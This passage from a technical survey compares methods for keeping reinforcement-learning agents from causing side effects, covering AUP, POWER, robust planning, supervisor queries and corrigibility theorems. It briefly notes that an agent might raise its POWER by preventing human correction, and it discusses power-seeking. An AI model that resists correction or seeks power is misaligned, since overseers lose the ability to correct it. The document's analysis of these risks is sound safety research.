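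The two distributions are the ends of a range. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) describes rewards that place random weights on k randomly chosen states. With k equal to 1, the reward is a single goal, and with suitable scaling, a very large k gives independent noise in every state. In a simpler version, where each chosen state is worth 1, closing off half of the world destroys the reward only if all k states were in that half. The average loss is then about 0.5 for one state, 0.25 for two, 0.03 for five and 0.001 for ten. A reward that can be earned in any of ten states is already as insensitive to the closure as a reward made of random numbers.

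Ollivier studied agents that prepare for a reward before they see it, and found a similar weakness in dense random rewards, which have a value in every state. Suppose such an agent can reach any state and stay there, hardly discounts the future, and can summarize its reward in only one number. To get the best average score on normally distributed random rewards, it should compare the reward at just two states and go to the better one. If only a single goal state had a reward, an agent using this strategy would almost always find zero at both states and learn nothing. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of dense random and single-goal rewards, or penalizing the variance of the score so that the agent doesn't do very badly on some tasks.

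A uniform distribution over goals has a different weakness, which is that it gives every state equal weight regardless of what the state contains. Suppose the world has a vase and a curtain, and half of its states have the curtain on the left. Permanently fixing the curtain on the right then incurs the same penalty as breaking the vase, 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care about some states much more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

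### When the average is the right quantity

So far the average has been a poor substitute for a guarantee about the correct reward, but Turner and colleagues describe a situation in which it is exactly the right measure for the agent to use. In their delayed-specification game, a person knows the correct reward and will tell the agent at a later time t. Until then the agent has only a probability distribution over rewards, and its goal is to maximize expected return over the whole period.

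Once the agent knows the reward, it should simply pursue it as well as possible. Before that, it has to follow a single policy whatever the reward turns out to be. Turner and colleagues prove that the expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a per-step scale, is the sum of two expected values:

- (1 − γ) × the discounted total, up to time t, of the average reward R̄ in each state visited
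- γ^(t+1) × POWER of the state at time t

The first term contains only an average reward because the agent can't yet adapt to the real one. The second averages what the agent can attain for each reward separately, because by then it can choose a different policy for each. POWER, a measure introduced in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, is this average optimal value with two corrections. It leaves out the reward in the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it rescales the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

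POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the optimal value of the random reward R. With independent uniform rewards, a dead end has a POWER of ½, and a state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a POWER of ⅔. In the world with 1,000 states, POWER is the expected highest reward, about 0.999. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes that such theorems show artificial agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, but POWER can measure an agent's options either way.

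If the person has the same chance p of revealing the reward at each step, the problem becomes an ordinary one. Until it hears otherwise, the agent should act as if its reward in each state were

(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × (average optimal value of s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Krakovna and colleagues also assumed a constant chance that the later task arrives, and Turner and colleagues describe the future-task method as approximately a special case, with rewards of 1 in a single state and all states equally likely. They also rewrite the formula so that it looks like AUP, with R̄ as the task reward and a penalty weight of p/(1 − p). An agent that expects its correction after about ten steps would use a weight of 1/9.

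The resemblance is incomplete because the rewritten penalty counts gains as a bonus. It subtracts the agent's average optimal value from that of an agent that has done nothing. The agent can't change what doing nothing would have led to, so this baseline doesn't affect its behavior. An agent that followed the formula would still have a reason to take the sushi if this raised its average optimal value by enough. The future-task method removes that reason by giving no credit for getting ahead of the reference agent, and AUP removes it by penalizing gains, but neither feature follows from the theorem. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing method as a solution to their game.

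The theorem also assumes that the person reveals the reward at a time that does not depend on the agent's actions. As Turner and colleagues warn, a real agent might increase its POWER by preventing the correction. The second term covers only the agent's own options, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes this restriction in both AUP and the future-task method.

Within its assumptions, the theorem answers the objection that an average ignores the worst case. If each of the 1,000 states is equally likely to be the goal, closing one state carries a 0.1% chance of total failure, and a large enough gain on the current task is worth that risk. But this conclusion depends on the assumed distribution. Closing half of the world lowers POWER by about 0.001 with independent random rewards and by 0.5 with single goals, so the current task would have to offer about 500 times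 as much with single goals to justify the same damage. The test on held-out rewards in Damage has already shown that random rewards can poorly represent what a designer wants.

Turner and colleagues concede that a designer's uncertainty about the correct reward is hard to specify in practice. They think existing methods produce behavior that is reasonably insensitive to the exact distribution, and leave it to later work to establish when this is true.

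## Which rewards should a guarantee cover?

The bounded class contains a reward for almost any purpose, including one that gives 1 for every step in which a particular egg is whole. If a guarantee covers this reward, breaking the egg counts as a disaster. A narrower class can exclude such rewards, but it may also exclude the correct one. The designer therefore has to ask whether a class contains the correct reward, whether an agent that respects the class can still do anything useful, and who supplies the features or metric that define it.

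### The egg and the kitchen

Suppose a robot is making an omelette, γ is 0.99, and the kitchen stays as it is whenever the robot does nothing. Breaking an egg has a worst loss of 99 over all bounded rewards, because the robot can no longer get any reward for a whole egg from the next step onwards. Setting the kitchen on fire also has a worst loss of 99, which is the largest possible. Any limit on the worst loss that allows the omelette therefore also allows the fire.

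Krakovna and colleagues raised this objection to rewards for reversibility. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the agent loses such a reward as soon as it starts cooking, and then has no reason to avoid further irreversible damage. The worst case over bounded rewards has the same problem, because in this kitchen it also depends only on whether the agent can return to the starting state.

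AUP compares each action with a no-op from the current state, so a robot that has already broken an egg would still get a penalty for burning down the kitchen. But this worst-case penalty grows with the number of irreversible steps, regardless of their size. Cracking three eggs one at a time would give a total penalty of about 297, while burning down the kitchen in a single step would give a penalty of 99.

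We can use an average to distinguish the harm of losing the egg from the harm of the fire. Suppose the robot may later face any one of 100 equally likely tasks, each worth 1 if the robot can complete it. The fire would make 95 of them impossible. One of those 95 needs this particular egg, and another needs the last dose of insulin in the fridge.

| Action | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
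| Break the egg | 0.01 | 1 |
| Throw away the insulin | 0.01 | 1 |
| Burn the kitchen | 0.95 | 1 |

The average ranks the fire far above the egg, but it gives the insulin the same score as the egg, which hides a total loss for whoever needs the insulin. Neither column can distinguish the insulin from the egg, because they differ in how much people care about them, and the list of tasks doesn't include that information.

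Worst-case loss can also rank damage by severity if the designer narrows the class of rewards. Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of two features, "egg whole" and "kitchen standing", with a weight of at most 0.01 on the egg and at most 1 on the kitchen. The worst loss from breaking the egg falls to 0.99, while the fire, which destroys both, still has a worst loss of about 100. A limit of 10 then allows the omelette and forbids the fire. But the designer has to choose the 0.01 bound correctly. If the egg belongs to a rare bird and its correct weight is 1, breaking it loses 99, and the guarantee does not cover that reward.

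### Declining to name the candidates

Turner and colleagues decline to make this choice. They write that a designer may be unable to specify "a reasonable feasible set of reward functions" for robust planning, or to list every constraint that matters. They argue that misspecification is hard to foresee, so a method should assume as little as possible about what the designer got wrong. A set of candidate reward functions that all omit the insulin fails in the same way as a single reward function that omits it.

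The drawback is that none of their proofs covers the correct reward, and they rely on correlation between attainable utilities instead. They also suggest a way to bring in knowledge without defining a class of rewards. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep the Q-values it learned for all three as the auxiliary rewards for a more ambitious job. The agent would then be penalized for breaking vases, making messes and interfering with the widget equipment. This is a sensible source of auxiliary rewards, but what the penalty protects now depends on the agent's training history, which doesn't include insulin.

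Robust planners instead begin with a set of possible rewards. The set can start out wide, because the planner can narrow it by asking questions. Regan and Boutilier tested a strategy called "halve largest gap", which asks about the part of the reward with the widest range of possible values. If each of ten weights could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, eight yes-or-no questions per weight would narrow every range to less than 0.01. Each answer removes rewards from the set, so the worst loss can't rise. However, if the correct reward depends on an eleventh feature, these 80 answers won't reveal that.

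How the planner handles the remaining uncertainty also matters. Regan and Boutilier compared policies that minimize the maximum regret with policies that maximize the lowest possible return. The regret-based policies did much better under the true reward but took much longer to compute.

### Asking which features may change

A supervisor may find it easier to say what the agent may change than to assign numerical values to those changes. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features of the world into free ones, which the agent may change, locked ones, which it must not, and unknown ones. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the supervisor says otherwise. It finds its plan with a linear program that rules out every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

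In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require it to open a door, and some of those also require it to move one of two boxes. The building also has a third box and another door, but the robot needn't ask about them because no optimal plan would disturb them, whatever the supervisor allowed. Their first algorithm finds the features worth asking about. If the robot may ask only one question, covering a few features, a second algorithm picks the question with the smallest maximum regret compared with the best question it could have asked. In tests on a small grid with ten carpets, this second algorithm always matched an exhaustive search. Its advantage over a quicker greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

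This approach deals with the egg and the kitchen directly, because the supervisor can free the eggs and lock everything else. But it can be too strict to allow any useful action. If every route to the switch changes some unknown feature, the robot can only stand still. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, point out that standing still is trivially safe, so they also require the robot to reach its goal. Their robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists.

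The order of the questions affects how many the robot has to ask. In their example, recast with household objects, two routes both cross a carpet. One also requires moving a box, and the other requires opening a door. The carpet is free with probability 0.5, and the box and the door with probability 0.6 each. A robot that asks about the carpet first asks 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. A robot that starts with the feature most likely to be free asks 2.24.

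Locking a feature preserves its value, but not necessarily what the robot can do later. A supervisor would naturally free the battery level of a robot that has to move around. The robot may then drain the battery on its way to the switch and lose the ability to make two deliveries, without changing any locked feature. The method also protects only what the features describe. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot is given its features and that the supervisor understands them. If no feature records whether the insulin is still in the fridge, the robot can't ask about it.

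### Inferring what people want

Turner and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Shah and colleagues that uses information about people's preferences already present in the initial state. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been careful around it. The method assumes that the correct reward is linear in features of the state, while Turner and colleagues do not.

Such evidence could greatly shrink a linear class without taking any of the supervisor's time. It would be weakest for things that nobody has yet had a reason to protect. If somebody put the insulin in the fridge this morning, finding it there now is little evidence of how much it matters. A guarantee based on the inferred class should therefore cover a wide range of weights for features that the initial state provides little information about.

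Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the reward function that the designer wrote as an observation of the true objective. Several true objectives may be compatible with that observation, and an agent can plan cautiously over all of them. If a designer wrote and tested a cleaning reward in rooms without vases, the reward's omission of vases is weak evidence that they don't matter, so a cautious agent would leave them alone.

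*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) groups inverse reward design with methods that redesign the agent's reward, and Zhang and colleagues' queries with methods that constrain its actions. A redesigned reward lets the agent accept a little damage for a large benefit, while a locked feature forbids minor damage as strictly as major damage. But the trade-off is only as good as the set of objectives the agent considers plausible. Caution over the whole set will not help if the set has no feature for insulin. And if the set contains every bounded reward and the evidence excludes none of them, the problem from the egg and kitchen example returns.

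### Counting what other people can do

All these methods focus on what one designer or supervisor wants. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the other people and agents who will use the same environment. Its agent has a probability distribution over value functions, each of which gives the return somebody else can expect from the state the agent leaves behind. When the agent finishes, it adds a summary of these values to its own reward. Unlike AUP, this measures what the people affected can do, including things the agent can't.

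Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer several summaries, and an example shows how much the choice among them matters. Several agents enter a grid from different places, and each wants to play with a doll. The first to play has to decide where to leave it.

| What the agent adds to its own reward | Where it leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| Average value for the others | Closer to most of them |
| Lowest value for any of them | Where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
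| Average value, with no credit for improving on the initial state | Where it was, because moving it would hurt one agent |

They also describe versions with a separate weight for each agent, and one based only on the agent that would be worst off after weighting.

The version based on the lowest value can miss a large loss to anyone who isn't the worst off. Suppose one neighbor can expect a return of −100 whatever the agent does, and the agent's action would lower another neighbor's return from 10 to −50. The lowest value is −100 either way, so the agent has no reason to spare the second neighbor. Measuring each person's loss relative to the no-op would detect this loss.

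Considerate agents can still get a lot done. In one experiment, two agents need the same key to make a box. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so the first agent returns it if it gives the other's reward more than 1/90 of the weight of its own. If it gives the other's reward more weight than its own, it lets the other agent use the key first.

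The same example shows why the weights are hard to choose. If the designer recorded the second agent's rewards in units a hundred times larger, its saving would shrink to 0.9, and an agent that weighted both rewards equally would keep the key. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. They suggest using observation, simulation or crowdsourcing to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions, but leave open how to do so. A guarantee for every value function in such a distribution would cover purposes that people have, but it would miss anyone the designer failed to observe.

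### A theorem for any list

Nayebi proves that an agent with an AUP-style penalty accepts correction, and the proof works for any list of auxiliary utilities. The theorem is about correction, so it doesn't provide the missing guarantee for unlisted rewards.

The simplest version has a single round. An assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop its action. Its objective adds up five utilities, weighted so that the earlier ones take priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding impact and doing the task. Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, has an impact penalty of zero, and does the task as well as it can within those constraints.

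The impact penalty depends only on changes in the expected values of the utilities the designer lists. If the designer listed only one, which measures whether the off-switch works, an action that breaks every vase in the building would have a penalty of zero, and the theorem would still be true.

If an action gets zero penalty under Nayebi's method, it also leaves the expected value of every weighted sum of the listed utilities unchanged, because expected value is linear. AUP's original penalty has no such guarantee, because attainable utility isn't linear. Nayebi's penalty measures how good the state is expected to be, not what the agent could still achieve from there, so it can miss the loss of an ability. For example, if the listed utilities are "X has its parcel" and "Y has its parcel", draining the battery before any delivery changes neither, even though the agent can no longer deliver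 the parcels. To protect an ability, the designer has to list a utility that measures it, as Nayebi does for the off-switch.

Protection for unlisted purposes has to come mainly from the person who approves the action. Nayebi proves that the assistant benefits people on average if the person stops every action with a lower expected utility than shutting down, and if shutting down is not harmful on average. If the person is not vigilant, an assistant can meet all the conditions for accepting correction and still do harm. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything.

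### How much a designer would have to say

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) quantifies the information that a safe objective needs. It studies a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for the correct reward. It assumes that the correct rewards of different outcomes are independent random numbers, as in AUP's small grid levels, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other.

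A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is set between what a policy with no information would achieve and the much worse result of skillfully pursuing an unrelated reward. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the correct reward. D measures how far the threshold is above the result of pursuing an unrelated reward. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. If the threshold is 0.5 and the result of pursuing an unrelated reward is about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer then has to supply at least 2.3 million bits.

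The division by p arises because the agent may not be able to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer has to name about 1/p of them before the list is likely to include one it can reach. For a coding agent whose outcomes are whole histories of prompts, data and logs, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

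The theorem doesn't apply directly to AUP, because it requires a proxy that depends on the correct reward but otherwise contains no information about the environment, whereas AUP calculates its penalty from what the agent learns about its environment. The theorem still suggests that a class of independent rewards is a poor basis for a guarantee, because independence means people can't generalize from the outcomes they have considered to the ones they haven't.

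Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes that share the same reward hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This is plausible for near-duplicates, but a designer who uses a few broad features gets much larger groups, such as all outcomes in which the kitchen is still standing. A capable agent could reach that group in almost any environment, so p would be close to 1 and the lower bound would fall to a few bits. A small lower bound doesn't prove that a few bits are enough. This bound also holds only if every outcome in the group really has the same reward, and a standing kitchen without insulin may not be as good as one with it.

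They describe two other ways to avoid the problem, one of which is to limit how hard the agent optimizes. They prove that, under mild conditions, a proxy with very little information can still produce better results than an uninformed policy if the agent stays close enough to uninformed behavior. AUP also discourages departures from a default, but it measures them by changes in attainable utility, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

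The other is to keep learning what people want while the agent works, instead of fixing the objective in advance. AUP is meant to keep people's corrections useful, and a correction can contain much less information than a full description of the correct reward. If the robot asks whether it may break this egg, the answer is a single bit, and nobody has to assign rewards to outcomes that will never come up.
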